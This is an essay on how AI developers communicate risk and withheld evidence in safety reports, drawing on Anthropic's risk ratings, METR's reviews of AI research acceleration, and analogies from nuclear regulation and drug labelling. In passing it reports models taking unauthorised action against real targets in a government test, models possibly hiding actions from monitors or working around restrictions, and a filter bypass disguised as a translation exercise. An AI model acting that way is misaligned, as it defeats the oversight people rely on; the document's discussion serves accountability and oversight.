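In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people lose trust, as developers may worry it will. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some saw only a number, some saw a number with a range, and some saw a sentence saying that the true figure could be higher or lower. People who were told about the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in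 words.

John Kerr and colleagues confirmed most of this in 2023, starting with an international experiment on Covid statistics with 10,519 people. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figure but did not affect trust in the source. A vague sentence about uncertainty lowered both. This is a reason for a developer to give a range, when it has one, instead of a phrase like "substantial uncertainty".

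Forecasters may also lose less credibility when something unlikely happens if they gave its probability in numbers. Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark gave people forecasts of natural hazards, some in words and some in numbers, and then told them that the unlikely event had occurred. People judged the forecaster less wrong and more credible if the forecast had been in numbers.

None of these experiments used AI safety documents. A statistics office has little to gain from a particular unemployment figure, whereas an AI company profits if people believe its models are safe. If the company gives a wide range for the likelihood of harm, readers might reasonably take it as a sign that the company should have waited before releasing the model.

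### Wording that makes the same risk look larger or smaller

The same figure can lead people to different decisions depending on how it is worded. Barbara McNeil and colleagues showed this in 1982 by asking people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carried an immediate risk of death, and radiation did not. Only 18% chose radiation when the figures gave the number of patients who survived, compared with 44% when they gave the number who died. A developer can avoid steering readers by giving both versions, as in "The filter blocked 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests and let 10 through."

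A change in risk can mislead people if they don't know the starting point. In 1995, Britain's medicines regulator warned that certain contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk rose from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the next year. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reported a rise in risk without a starting figure. Its reporters couldn't give before and after figures because Anthropic had described the risk only in words.

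A developer could convey how likely harm is by comparing it with a familiar risk such as driving. This can mislead people, although it may not offend them. In 1988, Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual advising managers of chemical plants not to compare a plant's emissions with driving or smoking, because neighbours would find this offensive. They preferred comparisons with the same risk at an earlier date, or with a legal standard. Two years later, Emilie Roth and colleagues tested the manual's examples and found that people's ratings bore little relation to its predictions.

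Comparing a risk limit with everyday deaths can mislead the public. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. With exactly 1,000 deaths, this averages one death every 10,000 years, while British roads kill about 1,600 people a year. Printing the two figures side by side could make a developer's model look implausibly safe, because the road figure counts real deaths and nobody has shown that any model meets the limit. The event could also kill far more than 1,000 people, most of whom would not have chosen the risk as drivers do. A comparison with the developer's previous model, using the same method for both, would be much more informative.

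### From "very low" to "low"

For nearly a year, Anthropic called the risk from misaligned models "very low" while the models became much more capable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) used the phrase first, and two later Anthropic reports repeated it.

| Date | Models | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
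| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low", but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Chiefly Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | "Low" |

Anthropic said the risk rose in April but still called it "very low". The headlines came in August, when that label changed, although the April increase may have been just as large.

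Anthropic also changed what the ratings covered. In February, it included harm from models that "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". The August threat model excludes honest mistakes, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. The four ratings therefore aren't directly comparable.

Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and would lean towards "medium". Without a definition, Mowshowitz and Anthropic can't settle whether the risk is "low" or "medium". "Low risk" is also vaguer than "unlikely", because risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

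Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", so its estimate had stayed roughly the same and only its confidence had fallen. By the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, that drop in confidence is a good reason to raise an overall rating. Mowshowitz agrees that so much uncertainty would justify "low" even for someone who accepted nearly all of Anthropic's claims. But Anthropic used the same two words when it corrected its February rating for biological weapons after finding the filter gap. Someone who saw only the two ratings could not tell that one change reflected general doubt and the other a specific failure.

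Anthropic's risk ratings may even contradict each other. Its eighth claim is that the risk from deliberately planted faults is "low". Mowshowitz argues that the total risk then can't be "very low", because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic could reply that it uses this claim to set planted faults aside, so the overall rating doesn't include them. If so, it should state that next to the rating.

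Readers also cannot easily tell what evidence would change the rating again. According to a cybersecurity blog's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the main reason for the change was a British government test of several models with their usual safeguards off and internet access on. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts. It is unclear whether 20 such runs would have made the risk "medium", or whether a harmless explanation would bring back "very low". Anthropic lists four main ways it might be wrong, including that models might be better at concealment than it believes or might change suddenly as they grow. Readers can learn from this list what to worry about, but not how much evidence would be enough to change the rating.

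With invented figures, Anthropic might have written:

> We put the chance that our current models contribute to a catastrophe in the next six months at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Our argument still supports the lower end, but recent incidents have made us less sure of it. We will raise this estimate if we find that a model has hidden a serious action from our monitors, and lower it if outside testers spend three months trying to hide such an action and fail.

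Most people will only ever see the document's risk labels, so they need to be able to question them. For specialists, the security blog is probably right that the labels are the least interesting content and that the descriptions of incidents are better because other people can check them.

### One company's risk and the world's

Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for covering both absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the chance that a company's models help cause a catastrophe. Marginal risk is how much those models add to the danger, given that other developers exist.

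Suppose four companies sell equally capable models, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a terrorist uses one of them to kill many people. If the terrorist is equally likely to pick any of the four, each company's absolute risk is 1 in 4,000. But if one company withdrew its model, the terrorist would use another, so each company's marginal risk is close to zero. All four could truthfully report that they add almost no risk, even though the public still faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year.

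Marginal risk is useful for deciding whether one company's withdrawal would help. A regulator who could restrain all four companies would care more about the total risk. The marginal figure is also easier to get wrong, because it depends on guesses about what competitors would do. For example, a company might make the world safer by sharing its safety research, or more dangerous by pushing rivals to hurry. A developer that reports both figures should label each, and should never answer a question about absolute risk with the marginal figure.

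### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic used a number in one part of its August report, stating publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News outlets repeated this. For example, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company did not believe its work was moving twice as fast.

The number matters because a doubling is a threshold in Anthropic's policy. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall abilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI (summarised in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic treats this as an early warning of a much more dangerous acceleration. It planned to have several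 stronger safeguards ready by then, such as keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development, but Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not close to finishing them.

METR found that the full version of the report, which the public could not read, was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

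METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a separate study of later progress, so it can't establish what was true in July.

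In Anthropic's defence, its best estimate really was below 2, and it thought the error more likely to lie in the reassuring direction. A company that reports its best estimate is not lying. But "not yet by a factor of 2" would be equally true of 1.1 and 1.97, and it sounds like a measurement. Anthropic left out both how close it was to the threshold and its own view that it might have crossed it, which were the two things a critic most needed to know. A fuller version takes only three sentences:

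> We estimate that AI has made our research nearly twice as fast. This estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, but the true speedup could be more than twofold. Our policy calls for stronger safeguards once AI has doubled our research speed, and some of those safeguards are not ready.

The public sentence also made it easy to confuse the speed of research with the rate at which models improve. Research could go twice as fast as it would without AI while models improved no faster than before, because each improvement had become harder to find. Benzinga's paraphrase is about the speed of research, and Cotra's summary of the threshold is about the rate of model improvement. A developer that reports how close it is to a threshold should use the measure that defines that threshold.

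### Whether to put numbers on unprecedented harm

The experiments on wording support using numbers, but they mostly concern things that people can measure or have seen before. No AI model has caused a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, so any probability given for one is a judgement. A precise figure may make people think it is based on more evidence than it is. Staff can also come to treat the figure as a target and adjust their assumptions until the result is acceptable.

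When the physicist Richard Feynman helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, he found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the managers' figure had greatly understated the danger. Because both groups had given numbers, Feynman could see that they disagreed by a factor of a thousand, which he might have missed if both had written "low".

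Anthropic gives a different reason for withholding a figure for the dangers of automated research. It says the probabilities are hard to assess and that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood. People can agree on a phrase while having different odds in mind. In 1951, American intelligence analysts jointly wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When their colleague Sherman Kent later asked what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If Anthropic's staff disagree that much, the range of their estimates would be worth publishing.

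Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives another reason for scepticism in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that nobody can confidently put a limit on the risk of losing control of AI even for the next few months, because AI might suddenly start improving itself much faster. Cotra also thinks companies' current claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and would rather they published far more of the underlying evidence. A probability published without its evidence would do little to meet that objection, because outsiders can dispute a figure only if they can see what went into it.

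Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence too, but they think trying improves a safety case because it shows which doubts matter most. They also tried using language models instead of human experts to make the estimates, so that other people could repeat the process. Repeating it would show whether the estimates are consistent, but consistent estimates could still be wrong.

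The case for publishing a number is strongest when the developer gives a range, calls it a judgement and explains the reasoning behind it. Readers would still lack a record of past forecasts, which the weather forecaster had. Developers can start building one by forecasting smaller events. Before releasing a model, a company could predict how many times in the next six months its monitors will catch the model working around a restriction, or how soon somebody will get past its filters. If it predicts two workarounds and its monitors catch forty, people will have reason to put less trust in its estimate for a catastrophe.

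## Withholding information without ending scrutiny

People need to see the evidence behind a developer's risk estimate to dispute it properly, but some of that evidence would be dangerous or unfair to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information. Some could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Developers can also cite privacy and the need to keep tests secure.

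### How strong the grounds are

The risk of helping attackers is the strongest reason to withhold information when somebody could use what is left out. That applies to a working method for getting past a filter, but mostly not to the filter's failure rate, which attackers can estimate by trying. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have designed codes assuming that the enemy will learn how they work, and have relied on a secret key that can be changed. AI safeguards have no such key, so keeping their workings secret does help. But if a safeguard would fail as soon as somebody read a description of it, readers should know that it is fragile. The reason for withholding information also weakens with time. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and Anthropic disclosed the gap in its contractors' filters after closing it.

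Commercial secrecy is harder to judge because the company claiming to need it also profits from it. Rivals could copy a training method, so hiding one protects a real investment. They could do much less with the number of times a model deceived its testers, which would mainly interest customers and the public. A developer can check its own motives by asking whether it would still remove a passage if the result were flattering. New models replace old ones within months, so trade secrets about AI lose value quickly, and a developer could often name a date for publishing the withheld text.

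Privacy rarely justifies withholding more than names and identifying details. Small groups need more care. If Anthropic had published the job titles of the 16 employees in its survey alongside their answers, colleagues might have recognised the two who thought the model could already replace a junior researcher. Anthropic instead published the number of people who gave each answer, which identified nobody.

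It is reasonable to keep most test questions secret, because later models might otherwise memorise them. Some details of monitoring can also need to be kept secret. Models learn from text on the web, so a future model could learn from a very detailed safety document which of its actions nobody checks. This risk justifies withholding a list of the unmonitored systems, but not the fact that some systems are unmonitored.

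### Five ways to handle a sensitive passage

Suppose that one of the 16 methods for getting past the virus filter had worked, and the developer has since fixed the weakness. It could handle the description of that method in any of these ways:

| Choice | What the developer writes | What a reader can still dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish | "One of 16 methods worked. The exact prompts are in the appendix." | Anything, including whether the 16 methods were really different |
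| Generalise | "One of 16 methods worked. The tester disguised the request as a translation exercise." | Whether the fix also covers similar disguises |
| Mark the gap and explain its role | "One of 16 methods worked. We have removed two paragraphs about it because people could copy it. Our claim that the filter is adequate depends on our fix for this method." | Whether so much should depend on one fix, and whether the danger of copying remains now that the fix is in place |
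| Show it to a trusted reviewer | The same text, plus "The AI Security Institute read the two paragraphs, and its testers failed to repeat the attack after our fix." | Whether the reviewer saw enough and tried hard enough |
| Withhold silently | "Our filter performed well in testing." | Almost nothing, because nobody outside knows that a method worked |

The developer should choose the most open of these options that avoids the harm it is worried about, and it can combine several. Generalising is often enough. In this case it gives a security researcher something to test, while an attacker learns little from the word "translation".

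A black bar shows readers where text is missing and roughly how much. They also need to know whether the conclusion would still hold without the withheld evidence. If it would, they can judge the argument as printed. Otherwise, they know they are relying on the word of the developer or a reviewer.

### Marked gaps and redaction statements

METR was already reporting on its own redactions in 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in an online comment that it had redacted details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato added that none of these redactions had affected METR's conclusions.

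Anthropic (2025) redacted parts of its October pilot risk report. It said it had removed text that would make misuse more likely, as well as commercial secrets whose publication would not benefit the public enough to justify revealing them. METR, Anthropic's technical employees and an internal team that stress-tests the company's safety arguments could read the full report. Anthropic asked METR and the internal team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

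METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) answers four questions that Anthropic had put to it:

- How much had Anthropic removed, and what kind of information was it?
- Did METR agree with the published reasons?
- Was the balance between the company's interests and the public's reasonable?
- Did any of the missing text matter to METR's disagreements with the report?

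METR found the redactions fairly small. They concerned how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers had some assurance that the rest of the text was complete. METR thought the balance was reasonable.

METR asked Anthropic to summarise one group of redactions. The report's argument relied partly on Claude Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, and on Opus 4.1 being similar to Opus 4. Anthropic had removed evidence for both points. It then added that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed, but it did not publish the estimate. METR said these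 were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment.

Readers could also dispute some of the argument without seeing the missing evidence. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. But it admitted that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in the reasoning it writes out before answering, and it gave the details only to METR. That admission alone is a reason to doubt the claim, and METR raised a similar doubt as a significant issue. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist of assurances, but it printed the questions, so critics could still point out what METR had failed to ask.

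The next report, from February 2026, had no redactions for METR to comment on, but that is a misleading measure of how much was withheld. METR pointed out that the argument about automated research relied heavily on evidence that was not public, including internal tests, the staff survey and Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic had never put this evidence in the document, so it had no need to redact it, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

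METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens with a statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

A footnote lists what that opening statement leaves out. Any company could have quietly withdrawn before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether others started and dropped out. The companies could also redact or anonymise private information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant. It set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction, partly to keep good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly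 defensible nor particularly relevant. These choices are understandable for a voluntary pilot, and METR deserves credit for listing them. But the list belongs next to the reassuring statement, because someone who read only that statement would think METR had been much less constrained.

Under its current terms, set out in a 14 October 2026 post about its approach to risk assessment, METR has the right to disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. This prevents a company from hiding that it redacted something important, but doesn't limit how much it can redact.

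The review that Jurkovic and colleagues published six days later still followed older terms, which let Anthropic redact any part of it or veto it. Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but did not change its conclusions. The new terms were first seriously tested in November.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR investigated whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup was due to AI. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at the company. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

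According to Brinsa, METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and learned when each had become available to most employees, so it could place them on the same timeline as released models. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information and redact anything that was not already public.

In its assessment, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where somebody can state the goal clearly and grade the result. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it.

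The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. How fast that score has risen since October 2025 depends on how one analyses the data:

| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
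| Index, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers uncertainty about each model's score, but not about the choice of method. METR thought most of the other methods fitted the data about equally well, so on the benchmarks alone, Anthropic's pace might have barely increased or nearly tripled. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

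METR's answer on AI's role is even harder to check. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup but stressed that this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because it concerns people's own tasks, not how fast the models improve.

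### What the redactions hid

Anthropic allowed METR to publish its highest-level conclusions but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR said so in the first paragraph of its assessment and later included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had seen but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much training methods had improved), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

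Readers can still dispute a good deal. A statistician could argue that 1.4 is the better estimate, or that the later rate looks more impressive than it is because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. METR itself raised the second possibility, and also warned that models are reaching the top of many of the benchmarks and that faster progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to real work.

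Outsiders can't judge whether the redacted evidence justified settling on "about twice" or crediting AI with 80% of the speedup. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. A second team could have read the same material and reasonably concluded that the speedup was much smaller or larger. Outsiders' inability to check might matter less if the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion, since one honest and competent reviewer would then probably be enough.

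Cotra thinks the difficulty extends beyond any one assessment. The field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, so it is too early to talk of "auditing" companies. An accountant who reads a company's private books at least applies rules that other accountants know. If only a few reviewers see the evidence about AI risk, other researchers will find it very hard to develop such rules.

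METR might have told readers more without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. With invented figures, it could have written:

> We saw six measures that we cannot describe. Two suggested less than 1.5 times the earlier rate, three suggested about twice, and one suggested more than three times. Without them, our estimate would have been 1.6, and we would have been much less sure of it.

Anthropic would have had to agree to this, and even a summary can occasionally help a rival. But readers would learn how far the hidden evidence had moved the estimate and how much that evidence conflicted. Anthropic could also let a second group of reviewers study the same material and publish their own estimate.

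A redaction statement covers only what a reviewer found. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so there was no finding to redact, but METR disclosed the change anyway. Reviewers should routinely list the questions that a company declined to answer or withdrew, as well as the answers it removed.

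### The exchange with Parliament

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment and asked about the basis for the redactions. Pip White (2026), the head of Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White said it had removed information that was highly commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers", so it would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information.

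White said, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, had already written much the same on X, according to Brinsa.

The argument about accelerating other developers is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and publishing methods for faster research would undermine that. But the argument also suits the company, because almost any valuable secret about AI research could help a rival go faster. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported on 5 November that Anthropic planned to start selling shares to the public later that month. The redactions may have served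 safety, the share price or both, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

The reply also gives a single reason for everything Anthropic removed. A description of a new training method could plainly help a competitor. It is less obvious how an estimate of AI's share of the speedup at each stage of training would help. If Anthropic had given a reason for each row of METR's table, Byrne could have challenged the weakest ones.

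White also does not mention any way for the committee to see the evidence in confidence. Commons committees can take evidence in private. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, though, and few MPs could interpret the data without help. But White praises Anthropic's work with the AI Security Institute, which has technical staff and experience of handling companies' secrets. Anthropic could let the institute read the missing evidence and tell the committee whether it supports METR's estimate.

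### Who decides in the nuclear industry

In the United States, a nuclear company cannot decide alone what to remove from a safety report. Anyone who wants to build or run a reactor must submit a safety analysis report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which publishes it without the parts that qualify for secrecy, such as trade secrets, personal information, and details of how a plant is protected against theft and sabotage.

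Section 2.390 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations requires a company that wants to protect a trade secret to mark the passage, state beside it the reason for withholding it, and explain in a sworn statement what harm publication would do. The commission then considers whether the company has kept the information confidential, whether it is already available elsewhere, and whether publishing it would substantially harm the company's competitive position, taking into account how much the information cost to develop and how easily others could duplicate it. Even if the claim meets these tests, the commission must weigh the harm against the public's right to know the basis for its decision. It can also let opponents in a licensing hearing read the withheld text under a protective order.

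Companies usually submit a full version and a public one. In Westinghouse's public reports, empty brackets show where the company has removed text, and small letters after the brackets refer to the reasons for withholding it listed in the company's sworn statement. A critic can therefore see which part of the argument depends on missing evidence and which reason for withholding it to dispute.

Anthropic's pilot report of October 2025 came fairly close to this. It marked where text had been removed, gave the grounds for removal, and was accompanied by an outside opinion on the balance it struck. The main difference is that Anthropic made the final decision about what to withhold. METR could only recommend changes to the pilot report, and in November 2026 it could only tell readers that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. California's SB 53 also leaves the decision to the developer,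 although it requires a justification.

A regulator can also withhold too much. In 2004, when officials had become more cautious after the September 11 attacks, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began withholding nearly all its documents about a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, that made fuel for the US Navy. In March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked there and could have started a nuclear chain reaction. The public found out more than a year later, from the commission's annual report to Congress. No published document had brackets marking where information had been removed, so people living near the plant could not see that something was missing and ask about it.

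## Writing a short version and testing it on readers

Brackets that mark missing text help only the people who open the full document. Most of the public will read no more than one page, so a developer that wants to hear their objections has to write a one-page version, link it to the evidence, and test whether readers understand it.

### Starting with what readers already believe

In the 1990s, Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for writing about risks. It begins with the reader's mental model, which is the picture somebody already has of how a danger works. The writer has to:

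1. Map what experts know about the risk, including whatever makes it larger or smaller.
2. Interview 20 or 30 likely readers, starting with an open question such as "Tell me about radon" so that the wording doesn't give away any answers. By the last interviews, few new beliefs come up.
3. Give a larger group a questionnaire to find out how common those beliefs are.
4. Compare the beliefs with the map, and write mainly about the gaps that would change what somebody does.
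5. Test the draft on new readers, and revise it until they understand it.

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. It decays within days, so the air soon clears once a contractor stops more from getting in. The researchers found that some people thought radon contaminated a house permanently, perhaps because they had heard how long nuclear waste lasts. People who believe that have little reason to test for it. When the researchers compared brochures, about half of the people who read the Environmental Protection Agency's either didn't know what a homeowner with high levels could do or thought nothing would help. Nearly everyone who read the researchers' own brochures knew that a contractor could fix the problem.

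A developer could do the same for the virus filter. The experts' map would start with someone who wants a virus, then show them opening an account, getting past the filter, receiving a correct answer, obtaining materials and keeping the cultures alive. Interviews might show that people expect staff to read every conversation, or think a filter either works completely or not at all. The second belief matters because someone who holds it will take "none of the 16 methods worked" as proof of safety. They may also not know how companies train a model, but the page can leave that out if it wouldn't change what they dispute.

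Interviews can also add to the experts' map. A hospital administrator who knows how slowly hospitals install security updates would probably mention it in conversation but might never write a formal objection.

### Page limits on environmental impact statements

US federal agencies have failed for decades to keep their environmental impact statements short. They must write one, and let the public comment on it, before they approve a project with major environmental effects. Rules from 1978 set a normal limit of 150 pages for the text, or 300 for unusually complex projects.

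The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) shows that those rules had little effect. The council, a White House office, found that 656 final statements averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447, and only 7% had 150 pages or fewer. Those counts include some material outside the limit, such as replies to public comments. But the main text alone, which the council counted for 2018, still averaged 489 pages and exceeded 300 in about half of the statements. Appendices, which have no limit, averaged another 1,042 pages over the whole period.

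Congress put the same limits into law in 2023 (Beveridge & Diamond, *Agency NEPA Guidance Comparison*, 2025). (NEPA is the law that requires the statements.) Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, compared statements on energy projects before and after the change. The average length fell from 317 pages to 269, but 35% of the later statements still exceeded 300. They counted every 500 words of main text as a page, so their figures aren't comparable with the council's. They also left out appendices, so part of the drop may be text that agencies moved there instead of cutting.

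The council notes that the prospect of lawsuits may lead agencies to write longer statements. AI developers have a similar incentive, because critics can attack an omission more easily than unnecessary detail. A developer will probably do better to write a separate one-page version than to try to shorten a 186-page risk report.

### One page that readers could not follow

A short document can still be hard to understand. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Illinois tested a one-page description of flood works on Hickory Creek in Joliet, Illinois. It came from a real environmental impact statement and was written at roughly the reading level of a 15-year-old. In the first study, 113 local high-school students read the page with some maps and answered questions. University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign's *Environmental Impact Statements Need To Be Made Easier To Decipher* reports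 that they scored not far above guessing on two of the three measures.

In *Communicating with Citizens*, Sullivan, Kuo and Prabhu (1997) then tried two improvements on 260 more students. One group got the original text with before-and-after pictures of the creek, and the other got the same pictures with an edited text.

| What readers had to do | Guessing | Original page | With pictures | With pictures and editing |
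| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall basic facts | 20% | 42% | 58% | 81% |
| Pick out how the creek would look | 33% | 40% | 80% | 89% |
| Predict effects on the environment | 50% | 57.5% | 79% | 83% |

The version that people understood best was also the longest, by almost half a page. The editor had followed seven simple rules:

- open with an overview
- break the text up with headings
- write the headings as questions
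- make them stand out
- use local landmarks
- explain technical terms where they occur
- put strings of measurements in bullets

The edited version replaced "Station 122 + 30", for instance, with a place near Washington Street. The editing cost $75, while the original statement had cost about $1 million. Students who read below the national average also passed the researchers' mark of 70% on all three measures when they used the edited version.

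The pictures probably can't help much with AI, because a filter's failure rate can't be photographed. Sullivan and colleagues did not test the editing alone, but it added 23 percentage points to recall of basic facts, the measure closest to what an AI summary has to convey. They also note that most environmental documents are much harder to read than this one, so simple editing might not be enough for those.

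Clear writing can help professionals too. In a draft conference paper, McKie reports that regulators spent 77% less time on average when they had easy-to-read versions of impact assessment summaries.

### Drug facts boxes

Magazine advertisements for prescription drugs in the United States include a "brief summary" of side effects, but readers usually can't tell from it how well the drug works. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, three doctors at Dartmouth, designed a replacement called the drug facts box, a one-page table that compares people who took the drug with people who took something else, often a placebo. The box for the sleeping pill Lunesta, for example, shows that people who took it fell asleep in 30 minutes, compared with 45 for those on a placebo, and slept 37 minutes longer.

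The doctors tested the box in two randomised trials, published in 2009. Wiencke describes the design in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*. Everyone saw advertisements for two drugs, with real data but invented names, and got either the boxes or the standard summaries. In the first trial, 231 people compared two heartburn drugs, one of which was clearly better. With the box, 70% recognised that the better one was "a lot more effective", compared with 8% without. In the second trial, on preventing heart disease, 72% of people with the box correctly identified how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% without. Of those without the box, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

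The box also affected which drug people would choose. According to WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?*, 68% of those who saw the box picked the objectively better drug. In the published results, the figure was 31% for those who hadn't seen it.

Much of this improvement must have come from the numbers, which the standard summaries left out. *Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020) reports an experiment that isolated the effect of format by giving 2,305 people in Britain the same medical facts as either a table or text. People with the table understood more, but the difference was 0.39 standard deviations, so the average table reader did better than about 65% of the text readers. After six weeks, the difference in recall was only 0.12. An AI developer should therefore concentrate first on which facts to include, and then put them in a table.

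Congress asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, to consider requiring something like the drug facts box. In *Implementation of Section 3507 of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, the FDA accepted that numbers help people recall and understand a drug's effects, but decided against requiring a standard format because many drugs have several uses and were tested in complicated trials. At a meeting of the agency's advisers, one asked how anyone would decide what belonged in the box.

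Each use of a drug has a separate drug facts box. A general-purpose AI model has far more uses than any drug, so the developer should write one page for each major claim rather than a single page on whether the model is "safe".

### When a summary becomes an advertisement

In 2020, Michael Blastland, Alexandra Freeman and colleagues published five rules for communicating evidence in *Nature*. The first is to inform people, not persuade them. The others are to offer balance without false balance, disclose uncertainty, state how good the evidence is, and warn people about misinformation they may encounter.

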